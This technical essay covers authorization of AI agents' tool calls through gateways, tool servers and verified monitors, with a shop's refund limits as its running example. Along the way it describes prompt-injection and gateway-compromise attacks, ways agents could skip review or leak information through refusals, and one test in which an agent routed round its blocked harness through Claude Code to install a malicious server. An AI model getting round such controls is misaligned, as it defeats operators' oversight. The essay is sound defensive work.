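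LiteLLM is a popular open-source gateway for language models. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), published by the cloud security company Wiz, estimates that about a third of cloud environments contain it. LiteLLM can hold keys for every model provider an organization uses, and its server handles every prompt and response sent through the gateway. It also connects to tools through MCP.

LiteLLM's MCP connection accepted two kinds of credential. One was a key that LiteLLM had issued. The other was a token from an outside service such as GitHub, which LiteLLM passed on for that service to verify. The authentication code worked as follows:

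1. It tested whether the credential was a valid LiteLLM key.
2. If the test failed, it assumed that the credential was a token for an outside service.
3. It replaced the failed result with an empty identity and let the request continue.

LiteLLM's code did not distinguish a genuine outside token from a meaningless string. An attacker without a key could therefore list and call the configured tools, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026). The configuration determined how many tools the attacker could reach. Shriki notes that one LiteLLM setting opens a tool server to every user, and that the attacker's empty identity counted as a user.

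The assumption in the second step is reasonable if the outside service verifies the token, because that service will reject a meaningless string. It is dangerous if LiteLLM connects to the tool server with its own stored credentials, because nobody verifies the caller. Version 1.84.0 fixes this by allowing the fallback only if an operator has explicitly configured every server in the request to use such tokens, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-59822*.

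Shriki reports that Wiz observed attackers exploiting the flaw on honeypots, decoy systems set up to attract attacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its catalogue of exploited flaws on 2 September 2026 and gave federal agencies until 16 September to fix it, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

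Some operators had configured LiteLLM so that attackers could get in without exploiting any flaw in its key check. Of 3,074 systems that Wiz could reach over the internet, 9.6% (about 295) accepted the default master key or required no authentication. When an operator configured no authentication, LiteLLM also treated every user as an administrator, a default that its developers have since changed.

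The authentication flaw let the attacker get past the check without altering it, so it isn't quite tampering. Other LiteLLM flaws did allow tampering. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes a chain of three that let an ordinary user become an administrator and run code on the server. That user could then rewrite the gateway's rules. In October, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) again reported flaws with similar consequences.

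Obsidian Security also demonstrated that an attacker who controls a gateway can insert tool calls into the model responses it passes to agents such as Claude Code. If the shop used the same gateway to check tool calls, the attacker could both insert a refund call and approve it. The harness would find refund_order in its table and send the call. A limit of 200 euros a day in the tool server would still apply, as long as the gateway couldn't change it.

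The shop can reduce the damage by giving the gateway less authority. If the gateway forwards the support agent's own token, an attacker who gets past the gateway's check without a valid token can't use the shop's tools. An attacker who takes over the gateway could steal tokens as they pass through, but would have to wait for a manager's token before deleting customers. If the gateway instead stores an account that may use all six tools, the attacker can delete customers immediately.

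### What a verified core proves

One way to verify a small monitor is with a mathematical proof, which goes further than testing because it covers every input that fits its assumptions. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, describe an authorization system with a core written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about a program. Before an agent starts a task, the application installs a policy with the permitted actions and limits on their use. Agenra then handles each call in these steps:

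1. A layer of Python code translates the proposed call and sends it to the core.
2. The core looks for permissions that cover everything the call will do. It needs a match in the user's permissions and another in a separate list that sets the application's own limits.
3. It checks any rules about where the arguments came from and which data may go to the destination.
4. If the call passes, the core deducts it from the quotas of the permissions it used.
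5. The Python layer runs the tool and reports the result to the core. A call that fails still uses up its quota.

Suppose a call would perform the action α on the resource *r*, with the arguments *x*. Permission number *k* matches if

α = αₖ ∧ r ∈ Rₖ ∧ keys(x) ⊆ Kₖ ∧ χₖ(x)

The permission must be for the same action as the call and include the call's resource. Every argument name must be on the permission's list Kₖ, and the argument values must satisfy its conditions χₖ. For the support agent, the action could be a refund, the resource could be the order in the open ticket, and the condition could be that the amount is between 1 and 50 euros.

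The quota counts uses, not euros, so it can't express the shop's daily limit exactly. The shop could allow four refunds a day of up to 50 euros each. That would keep the total within 200 euros, but it would refuse a fifth refund even if all five were for 5 euros each. The proofs also don't cover quotas that reset, so they would apply to only one day's refunds at a time.

Shivakumar and colleagues prove several properties of the system, partly in Lean and partly on paper:

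- Both permission lists cover every action that the core allows, and no permission exceeds its quota.
- If the policy says that an address must come from a particular lookup, the core uses only an address that this lookup returned.
- If the policy says that an argument must come from a particular operation, the core confirms that it did.
- If a person approves one exact call, the approval allows that call at most once.

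These are strong guarantees about the core, but they depend on conditions outside it. The main ones could fail in the shop as follows:

| Assumption | How it could fail in the shop |
|---|---|
| The policy is correct | A manager enters a limit of 500 euros instead of 50 |
| Tools do only what their declarations state | refund_order also sends a copy of the order to another company |
| Nobody can alter the core or the code that runs approved calls | The agent can run its own Python code in the same process |
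| Every relevant action goes through the core | A script uses the database password |
| The Python layer runs exactly the call that the core approved | It misreads a field, as Envoy's gateway did |
| Calls run one at a time | Two copies of the server approve refunds without sharing a count |

Agenra enforces the last condition by holding a lock until it has processed the tool's result. This works within one running copy of the system, but MCP's July version lets any copy of a server answer any request. If the shop ran two copies with separate counts, each could approve four refunds of 50 euros, and the agent could pay out 400 euros in a day even though both cores behaved as proved. The shop would need to make both copies use one shared count.

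By Anderson's standard, the Python layer is part of the monitor, as the supervisor was in GCOS III. Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that none of their proofs covers the complete system.

Proving the decision code correct would not by itself have prevented the flaws in Grackle, Envoy's gateway or LiteLLM, because they were all in the code around it. Grackle's tools left out the check, Envoy's gateway changed the call after checking it, and LiteLLM accepted callers without valid credentials. A proof is still useful for the parts of a policy that are hard to get right by inspection, such as quotas shared between several kinds of call.

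### A wider permission that blocks a legitimate refund

The first assumption in the table, that the policy is correct, is harder to satisfy than it looks. Shivakumar and colleagues give an example with deletions, adapted here to refunds. Suppose the support agent has two permissions, the first to refund order 18 once and the second to refund order 17 once. The monitor searches the permissions in order and uses the first one that matches and has quota left.

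A manager then widens the first permission to cover either order, expecting this to allow everything that the old policy allowed.

| Refunds requested | Old policy | Widened policy |
|---|---|---|
| 18, then 17 | Allows both | Allows both |
| 17, then 18 | Allows both | Allows the first, refuses the second |
| 17, then 17 again | Allows the first, refuses the second | Allows both |

Under the widened policy, a refund of order 17 uses up the first permission. The remaining permission covers order 17 but not order 18, so the monitor allows a forbidden second refund of order 17 and refuses a legitimate refund of order 18. A manager who tested only the sequence in the first row would have missed both problems.

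Agenra can check whether a new policy still allows every sequence of calls that the old one allowed. The researchers tried this on 51 policy changes that they wrote themselves. The checks approved all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. The checks also approved a real change that raised an open-source app builder's quota of free messages from five to ten.

A policy that preserves the old sequences can still be unsafe. In the researchers' test application, an agent sends a report to one person, once. Raising the sending quota to two kept every earlier sequence working but also let the agent send a second time, which the task forbade. The shop therefore needs someone to write a separate, correct statement of what must never happen.

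### Harness, gateway or tool server

The previous section considered checks below the tool interface. At the interface itself, the shop can check a call in the harness, the gateway or the tool server:

| Place | Calls it can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Every call that its own model proposes | Other programs can call the server directly |
| Gateway | Every call sent through it, to any server | It may hold credentials for many systems, and it can misread or change a call |
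| Tool server | Every call to its own tools | Each server's developer has to write the check correctly |

The best argument for the gateway is that one check is easier to verify than many. If the shop had 20 tool servers from different developers, some would probably repeat Grackle's mistake. A gateway also lets the shop control a server whose code it can't change. But an attacker who compromises the gateway can reach many servers at once, and the gateway doesn't protect a server that accepts connections from elsewhere.

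For its own tools, the shop should make the final decision in the tool server. The server can check the exact call it is about to run, so a gateway's misreading can't lead it to check one call and run another. It can also keep the day's refund total in one place. If the server had received the support agent's identity, it would have refused delete_customer even if an earlier component had approved a different name. If the gateway replaced that identity with its own powerful account, the server would make the same mistake as Grackle's backend.

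The harness and the gateway are still useful, but neither should be the only component that enforces the refund limits. The harness can identify which ticket is open and prompt a person to confirm an unusual refund. The gateway can block obviously forbidden calls early and record requests to all the servers.

The shop can't add its own rule to the email server, because an outside company runs it. The shop has to check the recipient in a gateway instead, and only the gateway should hold the password for the email service. An agent that connects to the service directly then can't send a message, because it has no credentials.

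## Using one rule for the list and the call, and what it costs

The shop's server makes two decisions about each tool, one when it sends the list and one when a call arrives. If its developers write a separate rule for each decision, the rules can become inconsistent. In the Kubernetes server, the operators' settings controlled the list but had no effect on the calls. The shop can avoid this by writing its policy once and using it for both decisions.

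### One predicate, used twice

Let permit(c, t, x, h, τ) be the function in the server's code that implements May, the shop's policy from the earlier argument. Like May, it takes the caller *c*, the tool *t*, the arguments *x*, the history of earlier calls *h* and the time *τ*. When a call arrives, the server evaluates permit with the actual values.

There are no arguments yet when the server makes the list. It therefore lists a tool if at least one choice of arguments would make permit true:

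listed(c, t, h, τ) ⇔ permit(c, t, x, h, τ) is true for some x

An invariant, meaning a statement that always holds, follows from this definition:

permit(c, t, x, h, τ) ⇒ listed(c, t, h, τ)

Every permitted call uses a listed tool, because the call's own arguments make permit true, and one such set of arguments is enough to list the tool. But the server can still refuse a call to a listed tool. For example, it lists refund_order because it permits a refund of 30 euros, but it refuses one of 80.

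Suppose the support agent has already refunded 180 euros today and Alice's ticket is open:

| Call by the support agent | On the list? | Permitted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_order, Alice's order | Yes | Yes | The agent may read orders |
| refund_order, 20 euros | Yes | Yes | The day's total reaches exactly 200 |
| refund_order, 30 euros | Yes | No | The total would be 210 |
| refund_order, 80 euros | Yes | No | The limit is 50 at a time |
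| send_email to Alice | Yes | Yes | Her ticket is open |
| send_email to Bob | Yes | No | His ticket is not open |
| delete_customer, any customer | No | No | No arguments would make permit true |

If the agent makes the 20-euro refund, no further refund is allowed that day, so by the definition refund_order should leave the list until midnight. MCP doesn't allow this, because a list may not change as a side effect of another request. An MCP server can instead list a tool if permit is true for some arguments and some possible history. This list includes every tool the original definition would list, and possibly more, so every permitted call is still to a listed tool.

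The invariant applies to the list and the call at the same moment. If the harness stores a list at 10:00 and sends a call at 10:03, the invariant doesn't guarantee that the two agree, so the server has to evaluate permit again when the call arrives.

### How Amazon computes the list

Amazon's gateway uses almost the same definition. According to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, a caller may list a tool if the policy would permit a call to it in at least one set of circumstances, but a particular call to a listed tool may still be refused.

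A server can't try every possible argument to find out whether any would work. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a shortcut called partial evaluation, in which the gateway fills in the values it already has and simplifies the rule. The earlier rule lets only John make refunds, and only below $500. For Mary, the condition on the name is false, so the whole rule is false and the gateway omits the tool. For John, only the condition on the amount remains, so the gateway lists the tool.

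If the simplified rule is too complicated to resolve, the server should list the tool, because the worst result is some wasted text and a refused call. Leaving out a tool that the agent may use would break the invariant and stop legitimate work.

The same AWS post overstates the benefit of filtering. It says filtering eliminates an entire class of risk because a model can't try to call a tool it doesn't know exists, but models can guess tool names or read them in documentation and tickets. The mistake does little harm here, because the gateway evaluates the call anyway.

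A more serious gap is that the policy covers only tools. MCP servers can also offer resources, which are data for the agent to read, and Amazon's gateway always allows requests for them. If the shop published its order records as resources, an agent not allowed to call read_order could still read them without a policy check.

### A gateway that recomputes the list

Salapa (2026), in *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises*, describes a gateway whose call function reuses its listing function. To make a list, the gateway looks up the caller's groups in the company directory and keeps the tools open to those groups. When a call arrives, it makes the list again and refuses the call if the requested tool isn't on it.

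Using one rule for the list and the call is a neat way to prevent the Kubernetes flaw, because developers have no second set of permissions to forget. It also handles most cases where a permission is withdrawn. The harness fetches and stores its list once per run, but the gateway looks up the caller's groups on every call, so a change in the directory takes effect on the next call.

But the recomputed list depends only on the caller and the tool. Salapa deliberately gives each system one general request tool, and the model composes whatever request it needs. The argument for this design is that narrow tools limit the model to operations a developer anticipated, even though current models can already use the interfaces of major business software well. As a result, only the rights attached to the caller's credential limit what the model does inside a system. With a general payment tool, the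 support agent could refund 5,000 euros unless the payment provider enforced the limit.

As a second control, Salapa's gateway requires the model to mark each call as risky or not, and a fresh instance of the same harness reviews the calls marked risky before any person does. A ticket that gets the model to make a bad refund could presumably also get it to mark the refund as safe, and the refund would then skip review. Salapa reports no benchmark, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

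### Narrowing the list to the user's request

An agent's permissions usually cover much more than its current task. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, extend OpenPort with a narrower rule for each request:

1. The gateway turns the user's message into an intent certificate, a short-lived record of the actions, records and amounts that the user asked for. It ignores attachments, web pages and tool results, because an attacker may have written them.
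2. It starts from the list that the agent's ordinary permissions allow, and removes every tool that the certificate doesn't justify.
3. When the agent proposes a call, the gateway checks the ordinary permissions again. It also checks that the certificate is still valid, and that the tool, the arguments and the expected effect all fit it.
4. If the call doesn't fit, the gateway refuses it or asks the user to clarify. If the call fits but is risky, the gateway may save it as a draft for a person to approve.

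A certificate can only remove permissions. If the model that writes it makes a mistake, the agent may keep more access than the request justifies, but never more than it had before.

Suppose a manager at the shop tells an assistant to refund 30 euros on order 17. The tool list shrinks to refund_order and perhaps read_order, and the gateway blocks a refund on order 18. The design suits the support agent less well, because it handles requests from customers, whose messages the shop can't treat as trusted instructions.

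Zhu and Wang compared filtering with checking on 12 small tasks, seven of which contained an attack or an ambiguous request. A fixed program stood in for the model.

| Protection | Unsafe actions that ran, of 7 | Unneeded high-risk tools shown, all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | 7 | 33 |
| Filtering the list | 2 | 0 |
| Checking the call | 0 | 33 |
| Filtering and checking | 0 | 0 |

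The researchers wrote the tasks themselves, so the results mainly confirm the logic. Filtering the tool list failed when the tool was appropriate but the call's arguments went beyond the request. Checking each call stopped those calls but left descriptions of unneeded tools in the model's context.

They also gave 54 attack tasks to each of three open-weight models:

| Model | Unsafe calls proposed with the full list | With the filtered list | Unsafe calls accepted after the check |
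|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50% | 44% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89% | 59% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93% | 70% | 0% |

These models are well behind current ones, which would probably propose fewer unsafe calls. Still, filtering helped every model tested but was far from enough for any of them.

The results were weaker in a fuller test, where the models also wrote the certificates. In 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, the gateway accepted 40 unsafe calls as drafts and ran none. It also completed none of the 108 harmless trials, so the lack of unsafe runs doesn't show that it can tell harmful calls from harmless ones. In 36 of the harmless trials the agent produced a draft, and in 67 it wrote a malformed call.

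In 24 of the 40 unsafe drafts, the agent had increased an amount, and the certificate either had no limit or had one too weak to catch the change. Zhu and Wang calculated afterwards that a stricter check would have rejected all 40, but it would also have cut the useful drafts from 36 to 15. The predicate can only enforce the limits it receives, and a model that reads a request may miss the number that matters. The shop avoids this problem because its limits of 50 and 200 euros are fixed.

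### What Microsoft and Amazon recommend

Microsoft recommends a policy check before every call, based on four of the five inputs to permit. The check omits history, and Microsoft acknowledges that its toolkit does not yet connect allowed calls that together do harm. The toolkit would enforce the 50-euro limit, but it would need the tool server's help to enforce the daily limit of 200.

AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* similarly recommends authorizing every call against a written policy before the tool runs, and passing along the identities of both the agent and the user. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* adds that the check should sit outside the agent and refuse anything that no rule allows. It also recommends showing the agent fewer tools, but for a different reason, which is that a model with hundreds of tools is more likely to choose badly.

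Both companies sell AI agent controls that do what they recommend, but their advice is close to what Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975.

### Four tests

A developer can test the finished system with four kinds of forbidden call. An ordinary program should send them using the agent's credentials, because a model might never attempt them, and the test would then pass without showing that the system blocks them.

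| Test | In the shop | Fault that a failure would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| An unlisted name | Call delete_customer on a dummy record | The server filters the list but not the calls |
| A withdrawn permission | Fetch the list, withdraw the right to make refunds, then request one | The server relies on an old decision |
| A forbidden argument | Request a refund of 51 euros | The server checks only the tool's name |
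| An exceeded total | Request five refunds of 49 euros | The server has no memory of earlier calls |

The developer should check the records as well as the error messages, since a server could return an error after sending the money. Each test also needs a matching call that should succeed, such as a refund of exactly 50 euros, because otherwise a server that refused every call would pass all four tests.

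The test of the refund total should spread refunds over several sessions and send some at the same time. For Amazon's gateway, AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* suggests giving each user a stable session identifier when a limit must cover several conversations. It also warns that a gateway without authentication merges the histories of all callers who send the same identifier, so one caller can use up another's allowance.

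The developer can also test the invariant by generating thousands of random calls, checking whether each would be permitted without running the tool, and comparing the results with a list made at the same moment. If any call to an unlisted tool is permitted, the list and the call check no longer use the same rule.

These tests are worth repeating whenever the policy changes, because the effect of a change can be hard to see. In an AWS example, a bulk discount is available on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition products. An editor then adds a condition that limits the exception to orders above 200. The new rule allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, even though the added condition makes it look stricter. Amazon's analysis software can report that the new policy is more permissive.

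Amazon's gateway can also run a new policy in a mode that records decisions without enforcing them, so the operator can find legitimate calls that the policy would refuse before it takes effect. This mode provides no protection, so someone has to remember to turn enforcement on.

### Delay and wrong refusals

Checking every call adds little delay. In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) measured the delay added by a firewall that intercepts an agent's tool calls. The firewall extracts all the text from a call's arguments, compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks, and applies the operator's policies. It can allow the call, block it or hold it for a person. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no more than 23.1 milliseconds.

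At 8.3 milliseconds per call, an agent that makes 50 calls in a task would wait about 0.4 seconds in total, which is often less than the time a model takes to produce a single response. The firewall in this test ran locally, so a gateway in another data centre would add network time. Microsoft reports that evaluating typical rules takes under a millisecond per call.

Wrong refusals are a bigger cost. The firewall blocked all 48 attacks in the researchers' collection, but it also refused 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. If each harmless call had the same independent chance of refusal, the chance of at least one wrong refusal in a task of 50 calls would be

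1 − (1 − 0.012)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.45

So nearly half of such tasks would run into one. Some agents would finish the task another way, while others would give up or ask for help.

However, the calls were not independent. All six refused calls were database queries that used OR to combine conditions, which resembles a common attack on databases. If the 500 calls had come from ten tasks of 50 calls each, and one analyst's task had contained all six queries, that task would have had six wrong refusals and the other nine would have had none. The shop's support agent can't run database queries, so this problem would probably never affect it. An analyst's agent might have queries wrongly refused every day until somebody added an exception for the query tool.

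These mistakes also come from guessing whether text looks like an attack. The shop's refund limit involves no guessing, because permit compares two numbers. So checking every call doesn't mean the shop will have a 1.2% error rate. Errors are more likely when a check depends on interpreting what somebody meant. For example, IntentFlow blocked more than half of the harmless tasks that involved hard-to-identify services.

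The perfect score against attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yuan and colleagues took the attacks from documented techniques that the patterns were also meant to recognize. They acknowledge that new variants may get through. The firewall also misses any call that doesn't pass through the software it has modified, despite the paper's subtitle, "No Tool Call Left Unchecked". It is a useful extra filter for suspicious content, but the shop would still need the check in its tool server.

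### How much can people approve?

Another way to handle doubtful calls is to ask a person. When the firewall holds a call, the agent stops completely for up to five minutes while a reviewer reads the tool's name, the arguments and the reasons for suspicion. This can work well for a few unusual calls. But if the support agent sends 120 emails a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, the reviewer has an hour of dull work every day and will be tempted to approve everything.

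Security engineers call this approval fatigue. AWS gives it as a reason not to make human approval the main control, and Zhu and Wang include an attacker who floods reviewers with plausible requests. The effect is plausible, but neither source measured how reviewers' accuracy falls as the number of requests rises, so it is hard to say how many approvals a day are too many.

Zhu and Wang's other tests give better evidence on how many requests reviewers would face. In one, the gateway sent a person 44 of 102 harmless requests, even though all had correct certificates. In the fuller test with models, reviewers would have received 76 drafts, 36 harmless and 40 unsafe. None of the unsafe drafts ran, but a tired reviewer who approved everything would have let all 40 run. The mix of drafts was artificial, and attacks would be much rarer in real use. That would probably make the reviewer's job harder,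 because someone who has approved hundreds of harmless drafts in a row isn't expecting an unsafe one.

The shop can limit approvals by having permit decide every case that a fixed rule can settle. A refund of 30 euros within the limits needs no approval, and a call to delete_customer should fail without a request for one. A person could then decide the cases where the shop wants judgment, such as whether a customer deserves 80 euros back. The approval can become part of the history that permit reads. In an AWS example, a rule permits a sale of shares only if a matching approval came within the previous hour.

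The shop also has to decide what happens when nobody answers a request. AWS recommends passing it to someone else after a time limit, so that a missed message doesn't silently block legitimate work. Letting the call run by default would be a mistake, because an attacker could wait until the office closed.

### What a refusal reveals

A refused call has no direct effect, but the agent still learns that the server refused it. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes how an attacker might use this. A malicious instruction leads the agent to request a protected resource, and the refusal reveals a fact about that resource. The agent then passes the fact on through a tool it is allowed to use.

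Suppose a stranger wants to know whether Bob is a customer of the shop. If the server answers "not allowed" for an order that exists and "not found" for one that doesn't, the agent can tell whether the order exists and mention it in its reply. One answer reveals very little, but a long series could reveal which records exist and which tools the shop protects.

Ordinary tracking of private data misses this leak. The labels described earlier follow data from one call to another, but a refused call returns no data to label. Chinaei's answer is a monitor called the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), which handles refusals as follows:

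1. It keeps a graph of the agent's tool calls and the data that passes between them.
2. When it refuses a call, it adds the refusal to the graph.
3. It links that refusal to the agent's next call, because the refusal may have influenced it.
4. It blocks a call if such a link leads to it.

Chinaei tested ARM on three hand-built attacks. One used a refusal, one passed untrusted data through an intermediate tool, and one hid untrusted data in a single field of a larger record. ARM blocked all three, while a simpler version without the graph blocked none. Each decision took under a millisecond.

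The test shows that the idea can work, but not that it would be practical. Chinaei did not measure how often ARM blocks harmless calls, and there is reason to expect that it would block many. If the shop's server refuses a refund of 80 euros, the sensible next step is to email the customer an explanation, but ARM would treat that email as suspicious and block it. As published, the algorithm also seems to record the blocked email as a new refusal, so it would block the next call too. A usable version would need a way for the agent to recover. ARM can also miss a leak if the agent makes other calls before passing the information on.

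For most systems, a better first step is to make refusals less informative. Hidden tools and nonexistent ones should produce the same error. They do in the code that Salapa published, because the gateway recomputes the caller's list, searches only that list, and finds neither kind of tool there. Similarly, a request for somebody else's order should get the same response as a request for an order that doesn't exist.

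Error messages can also reveal much more than whether something exists. In AWS's description of the least mature systems, errors pass internal addresses and details of the database's structure to the agent. An attacker who can get the agent to repeat an error then learns part of how the system is laid out.

The drawback of vague errors is that an honest agent can't correct a mistake it doesn't understand. Zhu and Wang favour specific error codes for this reason. One code means the agent should ask the user for clarification, and another means that repeating the same call is pointless. The shop can use both specific and vague errors. For a tool on the agent's list, the server can return an error that states the 50-euro limit, which the agent could already read in the tool's definition. For an unlisted tool, it should return only the general error and log the real reason for the shop's staff.

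### When a deployment can do less

Not every agent needs all of this. Microsoft concedes that trusting the agent's calls can be fine in a small demonstration. AWS describes five levels of maturity, and a policy decision on every call appears only at the fourth. The second level may well be enough for a small internal system. At that level, each agent has its own account with limited permissions, the tools check the format of their arguments, and each call has a time limit.

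Gore (2026), in *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, tested a lightweight setup for a developer who runs a coding agent on one computer. It combined a sandbox enforced by the operating system, a scanner for third-party instruction files, and two rules against commands that delete files. In the areas these controls covered, the agent's scores rose from 50–67% to 100%. The suite had only 23 simple tests, so a perfect score means the controls worked at a basic level.

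The agent could easily get around the two deletion rules by deleting files without the forbidden commands, but the rules were acceptable because the sandbox limited the damage. Adding another check can make a small system worse. Gore also tried a filter for malicious text but abandoned it. The filter was triggered in only one of the nine tests meant for it, and it flagged the file scanner as an attack.

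But a single user doesn't always mean low risk. In one test without the sandbox, Gore asked the agent to install a malicious tool server. The agent's harness couldn't do this, so the agent searched the computer, found a copy of Claude Code, and installed the server in that.

The shop could reasonably rely on a filtered list if the agent reads no text written by strangers, can't change anything important, and has no more access than its only user. Suppose the owner runs an agent on a laptop to draw charts from a copy of last year's sales figures with no customer names. The agent has one tool for reading the file and one for drawing, and a sandbox blocks the network. The harness will probably look up the tool's name anyway, and a wrong call would at worst produce a bad chart. If the owner later connects the same agent to the live database so it can correct customers' addresses, the server should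 check every call from the first day.
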